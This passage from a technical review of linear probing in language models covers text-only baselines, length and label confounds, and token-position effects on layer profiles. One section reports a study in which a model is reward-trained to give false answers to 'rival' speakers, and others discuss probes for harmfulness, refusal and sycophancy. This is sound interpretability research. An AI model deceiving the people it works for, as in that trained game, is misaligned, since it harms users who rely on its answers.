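The simplest check is a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words of each example but not the model's activations. Shuffling the labels cannot replace this check, because it breaks the labels' link to the wording as well as their link to the trait.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, compared probes with text-only baselines on Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering to creating. The 1,128 questions were divided equally among six levels, so guessing would give 16.7% accuracy. The probes reached about 90%, passing that mark at layers 2, 4, 4 and 11 in the four models. A classifier that used only word counts, with less weight on words common to many texts, scored 73%. Each level has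 typical verbs, such as "define" and "list" for remembering, "justify" for evaluating and "design" for creating. A baseline using sentence embeddings, which summarise the meaning of a whole text, scored 62%.

A classifier using only word counts thus achieved about three-quarters of the probes' margin over chance. Raimondi and Gabbrielli argue that the remaining gap reflects more than surface wording, and note that the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, while the text classifiers' errors were more scattered. This particular word-count classifier cannot match the probes, but it had to learn what each verb indicates from fewer than a thousand training questions, whereas a language model's embeddings already place words with similar uses near each other. A probe can therefore apply what it learns from "list" to "name" and still be relying on individual words. The probes also confused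 applying with creating, which are not neighbouring levels. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that this happened because questions at both levels are often phrased as commands, which is itself a surface cue.

Some traits are easier to predict from vocabulary than others. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists use to describe first impressions. They had three models each write about 275,000 messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then trained probes to recover the traits from each model's activations on its own messages. Even a message without the trait word could reveal the trait through its vocabulary.

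The probes beat a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, at most depths. Their scores rose quickly, peaked before or around the model's midpoint and then slowly declined. The bag-of-words classifier, however, scored nearly 20% higher for warmth than for competence. Deas and McKeown say this is partly because warmth tends to show in word choice, while competence shows more in style, such as the spelling "computors" from one "unintelligent" user in their data. Comparing the two probing curves directly would therefore mix any difference in how the model represents the traits with a difference in how easily vocabulary reveals them.

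### Why one baseline cannot identify a layer

A text-only baseline is a single number for all layers. Subtracting it lowers the whole profile equally and leaves the peak where it was. The same is true of any comparison between layers. Let s(l) be the probe's score at layer l, and let w(l) be weights that add up to zero, such as +1 for layer 20 and −1 for layer 5. For any baseline B,

Σ w(l)·[s(l) − B] = Σ w(l)·s(l)

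because B is multiplied by zero. A baseline of 73% can show that wording explains much of a probe's score, but it cannot show whether wording also explains why layer 20 scores higher than layer 5.

To answer that question, researchers need a layer profile for the wording itself. Braun (2026) measured such profiles in *Excess Separability* while testing whether probes can detect that a model saw benchmark questions during training. Braun took texts with the same label, split them by a surface feature, and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two groups apart. In Pythia, a family of open research models, probe accuracy varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers, with the largest range in a comparison of texts from different periods. Accuracy varied more across layers when the texts differed more on the surface.

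In Braun's simulations, when a surface difference became easier to read with depth, a test that assumed a flat baseline found an effect where none existed in up to 72% of runs. When the difference became harder to read with depth, the test missed real effects.

The proposed correction subtracts the surface profile from the main profile at each layer. To make the two comparable, Braun chooses a split that is about as easy to read at layer 0 as the difference under study. A trait study would divide examples without the trait into two groups by vocabulary, then probe for that division at every layer.

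The correction also adds noise. Repeating it with different random splits gave a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution used for the significance test. When Braun accounted for this variation, the paper's only significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745. A layer-by-layer baseline addresses the right question, but researchers need to report how much it changes when rebuilt.

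### Giving the same prompts to a second model

Word counts leave out much of what a prompt conveys. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ran its prompts through a second language model as a stronger control. The study gave 100 prompts asking for mildly inappropriate content, such as a message built on an unkind premise, to Llama 3.3 70B. The model responded to 42 with a clarifying question instead of an answer. A probe on the last prompt token predicted which prompts would get a clarifying question, with a peak balanced accuracy of 0.866.

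The study then trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of these responses. This probe reached 0.72 at the deepest layer tested. The study's explanation is that the prompts that led to clarifying questions were more ambiguous, and that any competent model represents ambiguity.

The control suggests that the small model's representation of the prompt is not enough to explain the large model's score. The gap of about 14 points could reflect the large model's own tendency to ask for clarification, but according to the paper, part of it may come from a more detailed representation of the same prompt. With only 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly four points. A second model of similar size that responds differently to these prompts would make a better comparison.

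At layer 20, the 70B model's profile is close to the small model's score, and it does not level off until layer 36. Between those layers, the model's own tendency might be appearing, or the model could be making the prompt's ambiguity easier for a probe to read. A single score from another model is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Testing on new data and altered wording

A probe that has learned the vocabulary or format of its training set should score lower on examples from elsewhere. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. They tested the probes on held-out examples from the same collections, then on AdvBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The table shows both accuracies, in per cent.

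| Model | First layer: familiar → new | Middle layer: familiar → new | Last layer: familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2 → 24.0 | 99.7 → 38.4 | 99.6 → 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9 → 23.3 | 99.6 → 31.7 | 99.5 → 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1 → 32.5 | 99.9 → 46.0 | 99.6 → 43.4 |

Since AdvBench contains only harmful requests, an accuracy of 24.0% means the probe labelled 76% of them harmless. Wang and colleagues stress that the probes fail at every layer, but the middle and last layers beat the first by 8 to 18 points on the new data, compared with less than 6 on familiar data. The middle and last layers score almost the same on familiar data, but on new data the last layer is 10 points better in Llama, while the middle layer is slightly better in the other two models. The layer that scores best on familiar data may therefore not be the one where the probe generalises best.

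Wang and colleagues also looked for the cues behind these failures. A classifier based on counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, so the collections were easy to separate by wording. They then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original AdvBench requests misclassified 74% to 79% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to nearly 100% of them correctly.

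This is good evidence that the probes relied on sentence structure, though they may have recovered after rephrasing because they treat any unfamiliar wording as harmless. They labelled most unfamiliar harmful requests in the AdvBench test harmless, and such a bias would improve their accuracy on rephrased harmless requests whatever cue they had learned. Individual words also misled the probes, which raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time on a set of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

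When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of each data set correctly. A probe's failure on new data therefore shows that it learned something specific to its training examples, not that the layer lacks a more general representation of harm.

### Probes that beat the baselines

Probes often beat text-only baselines, even when the wording is deliberately misleading. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it would change something, as booking a flight does. Much of their data came in sets of eight requests about the same scenario, one for each combination of properties, so the topic revealed little about the properties.

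On the main test, the probes identified all three properties correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for three text-only classifiers. The researchers then tested both on 220 requests worded to suggest a wrong label. One mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a reason to check live inventory, but the request already contained the number needed. The probes scored 58.2% to 62.3% on these requests, and the text-only classifiers 35.9% to 38.6%. The probes' lead grew, so they must have used information that the text-only classifiers could not extract. But the probes' accuracy fell by 30 to 34 points, which suggests that they also relied on surface cues.

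In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had its largest lead over the best text-only classifier when predicting whether a request would change something, scoring 97.3% against 79.5% on misleading requests. But the researchers defined this label by the literal verbs in the request, so a probe could do well just by recognising verbs. The smaller leads on outside information and processing, about 8 and 11 points, are better evidence that the probes detect more than words.

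Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested properties closer to behavioural traits. They probed for five judgements about a person in a story, including whether the person acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. They constructed stories without explicit labels for these judgements, and tested each probe on a type of scenario absent from its training data. In three of the five models, the probes beat a word-count classifier across most layers. However, the classifier used only the story, while the probes used activations from the point where the model gave its verdict, after it had reasoned step by step in writing. If the model had already written that the person acted on purpose, the probe could have drawn on that sentence.

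In Llama 3.1 8B, the properties appeared to differ in depth: Choo and colleagues' best layers were 14 for outside information, 7 for processing and 16 for changes. After selecting these layers, they ran the misleading requests only there. The probes were less affected by misleading wording than text-only classifiers were, but probes at other layers may do equally well.

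## Example length and coinciding labels: how a data set moves the peak

A data set can shift a layer profile even if no single word reveals the label. One trait's examples may be longer than another's, or a trait's label may coincide with the label for something else, such as politeness. Researchers noticed the effect of length during a dispute over BERT, which seemed to process grammar at lower layers than meaning.

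### Grammar before meaning in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, compared eight language tasks, from labelling parts of speech to working out which words refer to the same thing. They did not rely on single-layer probes, because a property may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it. Their probe for layer l instead received a weighted mix of that layer and all the layers below it. If S(l) is its score, the gain from adding layer l is

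Δ(l) = S(l) − S(l−1)

and the expected layer of a task is

E = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

where both sums run from layer 1 to the last layer. Anything the probe can solve from the word embeddings at layer 0 does not count. The expected layer is thus the average depth at which the score improves. Unlike the centre of mass, it ignores plateaus.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies (which word modifies which), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT repeats the steps of traditional language software in the traditional order, but found that this order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They labelled it as a sports team only after labelling it as what the player had smoked, so a later step in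 the traditional order corrected an earlier one.

The expected layer is sensitive to small gains near the top of the network. Suppose a score rises by 0.20 at layer 1, by 0.05 at layer 2 and by 0.05 at layer 10. The expected layer is 2.7, and the gain at layer 10 contributes more than 60% of that value, although it is only a sixth of the total improvement. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, called the measure a "layer torque" for this reason. They noted that the largest gain came within the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight tasks. They also re-examined Jawahar and colleagues' single-layer results for BERT, in which the best layers were 6, 7 and 9 for the three grammar tasks and 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12 for the five meaning tasks. Niu and colleagues judged the evidence for an ordered pipeline inconclusive.

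### Longer examples need more layers

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend found in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) that the order of the tasks also depends on how many words each example spans. They first reproduced the results of Tenney and colleagues with the 12-layer BERT on seven of the eight tasks. They then measured each example's context length, the distance between the first and last tokens that the probe has to classify. This can be two tokens for the name of a city, or twenty for a pronoun and the person it refers to.

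For four of the tasks, including coreference and dependencies, the expected layer rose as the researchers included longer examples. They then compared dependencies with named entities, the task of labelling names of people, places and organisations. Dependencies had the lower expected layer within every band of context lengths, but the higher one when all the named entities spanned 3 to 5 tokens and all the dependencies spanned 9 or more.

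Invented numbers show how this reversal works:

| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 | 7 | 80% | 6.2 |
| Task B | 4 | 8 | 20% | 4.8 |

Task A comes one layer earlier than task B on both short and long examples. Averaged over all examples, it comes 1.4 layers later, because most of its examples are long. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The average assumes that the probe's total gain is the same for short and long examples.

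Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 orderings of the seven tasks by choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orderings, so length does not make the order arbitrary, and some of the 196 require extreme mixes. More realistic mixes also had large effects. When the researchers gave both tasks in a pair the length mix of one of them, the gap within one pair grew by 1.24 layers, more than fiftyfold, the gap within another shrank by 86%, and some pairs switched order.

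Suppose a study illustrates openness (task A) with paragraphs about art and travel, and agreeableness (task B) with single sentences. It would report that agreeableness appears earlier in the network, even though it appears later when the examples are the same length. Such differences in length arise easily because some traits take more text to show than others. Assigning a role can also change the length. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that models gave with and without a role such as cardiologist. Answers given in a role tended to be longer, so the researchers had to check that the greater expert depth of these answers was not just a result of length.

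Applying the BERT result to traits involves some guesswork, because context length is a distance between particular words and the length of a whole text is only a rough substitute for it. A 200-word reply may flatter the user in its last sentence, close to the token the probe reads, or only in its first. For a trait, the comparable quantity is probably the distance between the words that express it and the token the probe reads. Trait studies could measure this distance but would first have to define it.

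Some differences in depth remain even when the examples are more closely controlled. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as one about a traveller stopping at an inn and one about a fox hiding behind a bush. They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. At each layer, they compared the paired sentences' neighbours among the other sentences and scored the similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1.

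Pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high from the central layers almost to the end. Because the measure needs a fixed number of tokens, the researchers used only three for paraphrases, but six gave essentially the same result on sentences that were long enough. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. This is better evidence for a difference in depth than a comparison of unmatched tasks. However, it shows that grammar is clear throughout the network and meaning is clearest in the middle, which is a weaker claim than that grammar comes first and meaning second.

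Two probes' accuracy curves can also differ because one label has more possible values than the other. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and for its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at all depths, while accuracy for the base form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. A language has a few inflections and thousands of base forms, many of them rare, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that this difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap. A trait study has the same problem if it compares a yes-or-no label for refusal with a five-point score for extraversion.

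### One set of labels with two meanings

Matching length and difficulty does not help if the label is ambiguous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The rules are to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Each trial therefore has two labels, the true bit and the prescribed answer, which are equal when the speaker is an ally and opposite when the speaker is a rival.

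A researcher who trains a "truth probe" on ally trials alone gives it exactly the labels that a "prescribed-answer probe" would get. The two probes are the same probe, with the same weights, and testing on more ally trials cannot show which property it detects. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Rival trials separate the two readings. Each label there is the reverse of the other, so for any probe

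AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B on the game until it answered every rival falsely. The model replied with letters whose meaning changed from trial to trial, so neither label matched a fixed output. Jayabahu then fitted one probe per layer on ally trials and another on a mixture of ally and rival trials, and tested both on new rival trials. In the final layer, the ally-trained probe's AUROC for truth averaged 0.006 over three training runs. The mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there to the end. In one of the runs, the profiles looked like this in the upper part of the network:

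| Layer (of 42) | Ally-trained probe, scored for truth | Same probe, scored for prescribed answer | Mixed probe, scored for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.354 | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| 27 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 29–42 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At some earlier layers, the ally-trained probe ranked the rival trials perfectly by truth. A researcher who saw only its truth scores would conclude that the model represents truth in its lower and middle layers and loses it around layer 26. Another researcher who had named the same label "prescribed answer" would report a property that emerges around layer 26. The two properties would appear to sit at different depths, even though both researchers used the same probe.

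An AUROC near 0 also indicates that the probe's ranking contains information, since an uninformative ranking would give 0.5. Reversing the ally-trained probe's ranking would turn 0.006 into 0.994. The ally trials don't show whether that ranking reflects the truth or something else that runs opposite to the truth on rival trials.

Coinciding labels do not always produce this collapse. When Jayabahu trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, one version learned to give every rival the same answer, but its ally-trained probe still scored 0.815 for truth in the final layer. The equivalent probe for a version of Mistral 7B that behaved similarly scored 0.969. The identity between the two AUROCs holds in these cases too, but it does not determine which property a probe will follow. Testing that requires examples on which the labels differ.

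The mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally-trained probe only about 350. Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from the extra examples. The true bit was still readable in the late layers, but the prompt stated it outright, so the mixed probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt that persisted in the residual stream.

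Jayabahu tested the second possibility with prompts that required the model to infer the bit by comparing two quantities under a stated rule. In a Gemma 2 9B that had only been instructed to play the game, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by about layer 24. This is evidence against simple copying on that task, although the model did not reliably deceive rivals on it. The data set also clearly moved the profile. The label was "the true bit" in both tasks, but it became readable by layer 4 when the prompt stated the bit and only after layer 16 when the model had to infer it.

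Refitting a probe can also create differences. Jayabahu tested an instructed Llama 3.1 8B with 14 variants of its system prompt and trained a new probe for each, using only ally trials. On rival trials, these probes' final-layer AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on a reference prompt and kept frozen, had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 across all 14 variants. On one variant, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same rival trials. The prompts changed the activations, but most of the spread in AUROC came from refitting the probe.

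A layer profile also requires fitting a new probe at each layer. If two properties coincide in the training data, the probe at layer 10 may detect one and the probe at layer 25 the other, and both will do well on held-out examples. Using one frozen probe does not solve this in general. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the task that stated the bit to the one that did not, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe is suitable for comparing prompts or training stages at one layer. The same property may lie along different directions at different layers, so researchers comparing layers have to refit the probe and should therefore separate the labels first.

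### When traits coincide with other attributes

Many trait data sets contain the same kind of ambiguity. If researchers tell a model to be extraverted and it always complies, "the prompt asks for extraversion" and "the response will be extraverted" are the same label. Jayabahu derives a simple formula for how often an instruction and the resulting behaviour agree, using instructions to be honest or deceptive. Applied to a trait, it is

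agreement = ½·[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

where d₁ is the share of responses that show the trait when the prompt asks for it, and d₀ is the share that show it when the prompt asks for the opposite. The formula assumes equal numbers of the two prompts and a yes-or-no judgement of each response. An agreement of 1 means that no analysis of these examples can separate the instruction from the behaviour. At 0.95, researchers need about 500 test examples to find 25 in which the two differ, and at 0.99 they need 2,500. An obedient model is therefore a poor subject for telling whether a layer represents the request for a trait or the trait itself.

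Other labels coincide only partly. Agreeable messages tend to be cheerful, and sycophantic ones tend to be polite. Including some examples where the two labels differ may not make a probe rely only on the intended trait. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe can give weight to a correlated attribute even when the trait's own features separate the training examples perfectly.

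The reason is that such a probe uses the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough without a penalty on large weights. Suppose the two examples closest to the boundary lie at +1 and −1 on an axis for agreeableness. A probe that uses only this axis leaves a gap of 1 on each side. If the same examples also lie at +1 and −1 on an axis for sentiment, using both axes equally widens the gap on each side to √2, about 1.41. The correlation between agreeableness and sentiment needs to hold only for the few examples nearest the boundary.

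The weight a probe gives each attribute depends on how widely that attribute separates the examples, which varies by layer. Sentiment can be easy to read in early layers, as it was in Sadeghi and Becker's measurements. If the agreeable examples in a data set are also the cheerful ones, a probe for agreeableness could score well from layer 4, even if agreeableness itself became readable only at layer 12. Sentiment would not raise the score of a conscientiousness probe trained on examples balanced for sentiment. The two profiles would differ in depth because of the choice of examples.

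In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite neutral replies in three steps towards sycophancy and three steps away from it. Across the seven levels, positive sentiment rose sharply with sycophancy and then levelled off. Politeness was highest in the neutral replies, and length did not change steadily. In this data set, sentiment could therefore stand in for sycophancy over much of the scale, but neither politeness nor length could do so across all of it. The researchers count positive sentiment among the characteristics of sycophancy, so whether it is a confound depends on how a study defines the trait.

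Scoring rules can create the same overlap. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examined replies to people who had described a personal conflict, keeping only those that told the person they were in the wrong. Even among these, replies that scored higher for social sycophancy were also more receptive, meaning more open and engaged in tone (correlation 0.64). Standard measures count validation and positivity as signs of both. A probe trained on these sycophancy scores could learn to detect a warm way of disagreeing.

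Two traits may also overlap with each other. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared directions for sycophancy and six personality traits in the middle layers of four small models. In preliminary results, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion. The models may represent the two traits similarly, or both sets of examples may contain the same enthusiastic style. In either case, the two probes may be partly detecting the same thing, so similar profiles for these traits would be weak evidence that they share a depth.

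### Building examples that separate the attributes

Matching examples for length is the most direct remedy, but a study that compares the depths of two traits needs to match length both within each pair of examples and across traits. For each Big Five trait, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) built 200 pairs of sentences, one high in the trait and one low, with the same length, topic and sentence structure. This prevents a probe from using length to predict the label, but it does not ensure that the pairs for openness are as long as the pairs for agreeableness.

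Where lengths already differ, researchers can draw a separate profile for each length band, as Slobodkin and colleagues recommend. They trained each probe on all the examples and divided only the test set, which keeps the training set large. The cost is noise. If a trait has 200 pairs in total and a quarter of them are for testing, four bands leave about 12 test pairs each. A less demanding option is to give both traits the same mix of lengths and compare their averages:

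difference = Σ [E(B, c) − E(A, c)]·P(c)

Here E(A, c) is the expected layer of trait A in length band c, and P(c) is the share of examples in that band under the common mix. In the invented table, this difference puts B one layer later than A whichever mix the researchers choose. If the gap between the traits varied across bands, the difference would depend on the mix, and the separate profiles would be more informative.

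Length is sometimes part of the trait. Extraverted people tend to talk more, so forcing extraverted and introverted replies to the same length removes some of what distinguishes them. Slobodkin and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step through which the task affects the expected layer. A profile made without length matching describes the trait as it naturally appears, while one made with matching describes whatever remains once length is equal.

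For coinciding labels, the remedy is to include examples in which the attributes come apart. A message of condolence is agreeable but sad, and a cheerful boast about humiliating a rival is positive but disagreeable. For sycophancy and politeness, a study could use four kinds of reply to a user who insists that 17 × 6 is 112:

| | Polite | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "Thank you, you're quite right, it is 112." | "Yeah, 112. Obviously." |
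| Not sycophantic | "Thank you for checking, but I make it 102." | "No. It's 102." |

When a data set has equal numbers of replies in each of the four combinations of politeness and sycophancy, politeness alone does not predict whether a reply is sycophantic. Choo and colleagues built much of their data this way.

Researchers can use the same cells to check what a probe has learned. They can train it on polite sycophantic replies and blunt corrections, where the attributes coincide, then test it on polite corrections and blunt sycophancy, where the two labels are opposites, as they are on Jayabahu's rival trials. An AUROC above 0.5 for sycophancy means that the probe mainly follows sycophancy, and one below 0.5 means that it mainly follows politeness. Running the test at every layer would show whether the probe changes from one to the other partway up the network. The main difficulty is writing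 natural examples for the rarer cells. Blunt sycophancy is unusual, and if a language model writes it awkwardly, the awkwardness becomes a new cue.

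## Which token is read and in what context

Every token has its own vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose which vectors to give the probe, even when the data set has matched lengths and well-separated labels. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering, computed its trait directions in the three usual ways: from the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt, and the average over the response. Its experiments used the response averages, at one layer for all traits. Researchers studying word meaning must also choose whether to show the model a word alone or in a sentence.

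### What the model computes at each position

Nobody uses the model's next-token predictions in the middle of a prompt, so a vector there affects the reply only through later tokens that attend to it. At the last prompt token, the model predicts the first token of its reply. Once the reply has begun, the model is continuing a text that may already show the trait. If a reply opens with "Wow, great question!!", a probe for extraversion can detect the exclamation marks in the embeddings, so a probe on activations averaged over the response may score well at layer 0. The last prompt token offers no such cue. The same trait in the same model could therefore have a flat profile across layers in a study that averages over the response and a rising one in a study that reads the last prompt token.

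Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, measured how much a model's emotion representations change over the few tokens between a user's message and the reply. They found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging its activations on stories about characters with each emotion. They then wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, such as a user who dismisses weeks of chest pain as nothing to worry about. About two-thirds of the way through the network, they compared emotion scores at the punctuation ending the message with those at the colon just before the reply, and found almost no correlation (0.11). Scores at the colon predicted those in the reply better than scores at the punctuation did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.59.

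So a probe at the end of the user's message would mostly detect the user's emotion, while a probe at the colon would mostly detect the emotion of the coming reply. Eight messages is a small sample, but research on refusal found a similar pattern. Chat models wrap each request in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that activations at the user's last token clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, they clustered by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped with the other accepted requests. If the model refuses every harmful request in a data set and accepts every harmless one, the labels for harmfulness and refusal are identical, and the choice of token can determine which of the two the probe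 detects.

### How one property gets several profiles

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared layers, using pairs of prompts that differed in one word. In one pair, a user said that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. At the changed word, the two prompts' "happy" scores differed most in the early layers. At the tokens about the party, the scores were almost the same in the early layers but still differed in the late layers. This difference was very pronounced at the colon before the reply. The peak for happiness would therefore be in an early layer at one token and a late layer at another, within a single prompt.

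The same happened when a text referred back to someone. In 16 examples, two people felt different emotions. At the emotion words, the scores for the matching emotion were high from the early layers onwards. At a later "her" or "him", they were low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, as the model retrieved what it had stored about that person. For this reason, a trait may appear at different depths depending on whether the data set names it near the token being read or requires the model to look back for it.

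Preferences move between tokens in a similar way. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, to choose between pairs of tasks, and used its choices to score how much it favoured each task. They trained probes to predict these scores from the token that closes the user's turn. They also ran two interventions. In the first, they added the preference direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. In the second, they copied the closing token's activations from a run in which the two tasks appeared in the opposite order.

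| Test | Token | Layers with the strongest results |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | End of the user's turn | 26–35, best at 32 |
| Adding and subtracting the direction | Words of the two tasks | 17–26, best at 23 |
| Copying activations | End of the user's turn | 28–34 |

Copying the closing token's activations reversed the model's choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, but hardly ever at layer 24 or below, or at layer 35. Gilg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model forms its evaluation on the task words, stores the resulting choice at the closing token, and has finished reading it by layer 35. The probe still predicted preferences well beyond that layer. If this account is right, the layer of the preference depends on whether it is measured at the task words or the closing token.

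Averaging over tokens can move a peak as well. Suppose that k of a text's T tokens carry a trait signal of size δ, and that every token also has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

(k/T)·δ / (σ/√T) = (k/√T)·(δ/σ)

whereas a single token that carries the signal has a ratio of δ/σ. Averaging helps only if k is greater than √T. In a text of 100 tokens, the ratio for the average is three times that of a single carrier token when 30 tokens carry the signal, but only 0.4 times when four do. (Neighbouring tokens usually share some of their noise, so real averages gain less than this.)

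The number k can also change with depth. In the marriage example, the early layers showed the emotion mainly at "hard" or "good", while later layers showed it at many of the words that followed. If k grew from 1 to 30 between two layers, the signal in the average would grow thirtyfold even if δ stayed the same. A profile of averages would then rise with depth because the signal had spread to more tokens.

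This spread may differ from trait to trait. Zhang and colleagues found that the agreeableness feature they selected responded to words of empathy and compassion, while the conscientiousness feature often peaked at the boundary after a clause. Reading the final token of a sentence would favour conscientiousness, and averaging over the sentence might favour agreeableness. Researchers who used only one of these methods could mistake the resulting difference between traits for a property of the layers.

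Small shifts in token position sometimes matter too. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) probed a model for whether a prompt involved pain or pleasure, and for how intense it was. Probes perfectly distinguished pain from pleasure at the last token in the first two layers. Intensity was much easier to read when the search covered the last five tokens. For pain, the best R² was 0.700 in the vectors entering a layer (layer 11, second-last token) and 0.711 in the vectors leaving a layer (layer 15, fourth-last token), so nearly equal scores came from layers four apart.

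In other cases the exact token hardly matters. Gilg and colleagues tried three tokens between the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply, and in Gemma their best scores were within 0.01 of each other. The best layer shifted from 32 at the closing token to 29 at the token that names the assistant role, but both lie on a broad plateau of similar scores. Averaging over the task's words gave visibly worse scores. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, the directions for one trait from the last prompt token, the prompt average and the response average were reasonably similar at layer 18. But the direction from the prompt average changed the model's questionnaire choices most reliably, while the one from the last prompt token did not change them reliably.

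### Words alone and words in sentences

Tests of position usually cover one or two properties in one or two models. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compared 58 properties of English words across ten models. Most of the properties come from people's ratings or reaction times, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is, how strongly it suggests a taste or a movement, and how quickly people recognise it. Others, such as frequency, come from counts in large collections of text. Five of the models were encoders such as BERT, in which each token can draw on the words on both sides of it. The other five were decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters. In a decoder, the usual design for chat models, each token can draw only on itself and what comes before it.

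Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vector in three ways:

- isolated, with the word as the whole input;
- template, with the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?";
- averaged, with the mean of the word's vectors in 50 sentences taken from web text.

The study fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights for each combination of property, model, layer and method, using random sets of 4,000 words. It repeated the fitting ten times with five-fold cross-validation. Its main score was selectivity, the R² on the real ratings minus the R² on shuffled ones.

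Putting words in context raised the median selectivity by 0.112, and all 58 properties improved. Averaging over 50 sentences worked slightly better than using the template. Isolated words gave more uneven curves with later peaks, while words in context gave flatter curves that stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the network. The differences between methods were about as large as the differences between models. So, without either making an error, a researcher who used isolated words could report that a property is localised in the later layers, while one who used sentences could report that it is available almost throughout.

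The template improves decoding even though it gives the decoder no extra information about the particular word. The words before the target are the same every time, and the target's vector cannot draw on the question mark after it. The template must therefore change how the model processes the word, perhaps because a bare word is an unusual input. Averaging over 50 sentences cancels much of what is peculiar to each sentence, and so produces a vector that the model never computes at any single token. A trait probe applied to one reply does not benefit from this averaging.

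The final layer was never the best for any property in any model. In the decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network in only 0.86% of cases. In the encoders, it was there in 7.41% of cases when layers were scored by selectivity and 29.66% when they were scored by plain R², so the choice of score can also affect how often a late layer is best.

### A depth order shared by ten models

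The same study contains some of the strongest evidence that different properties become readable at different depths. Tikhomirova and Wulff summarised each profile by its centre of mass, after subtracting the worst layer's score so that the constant part of the curve did not pull the centre towards the middle. The centre of a nearly flat curve then depends on small differences between layers, which could be noise.

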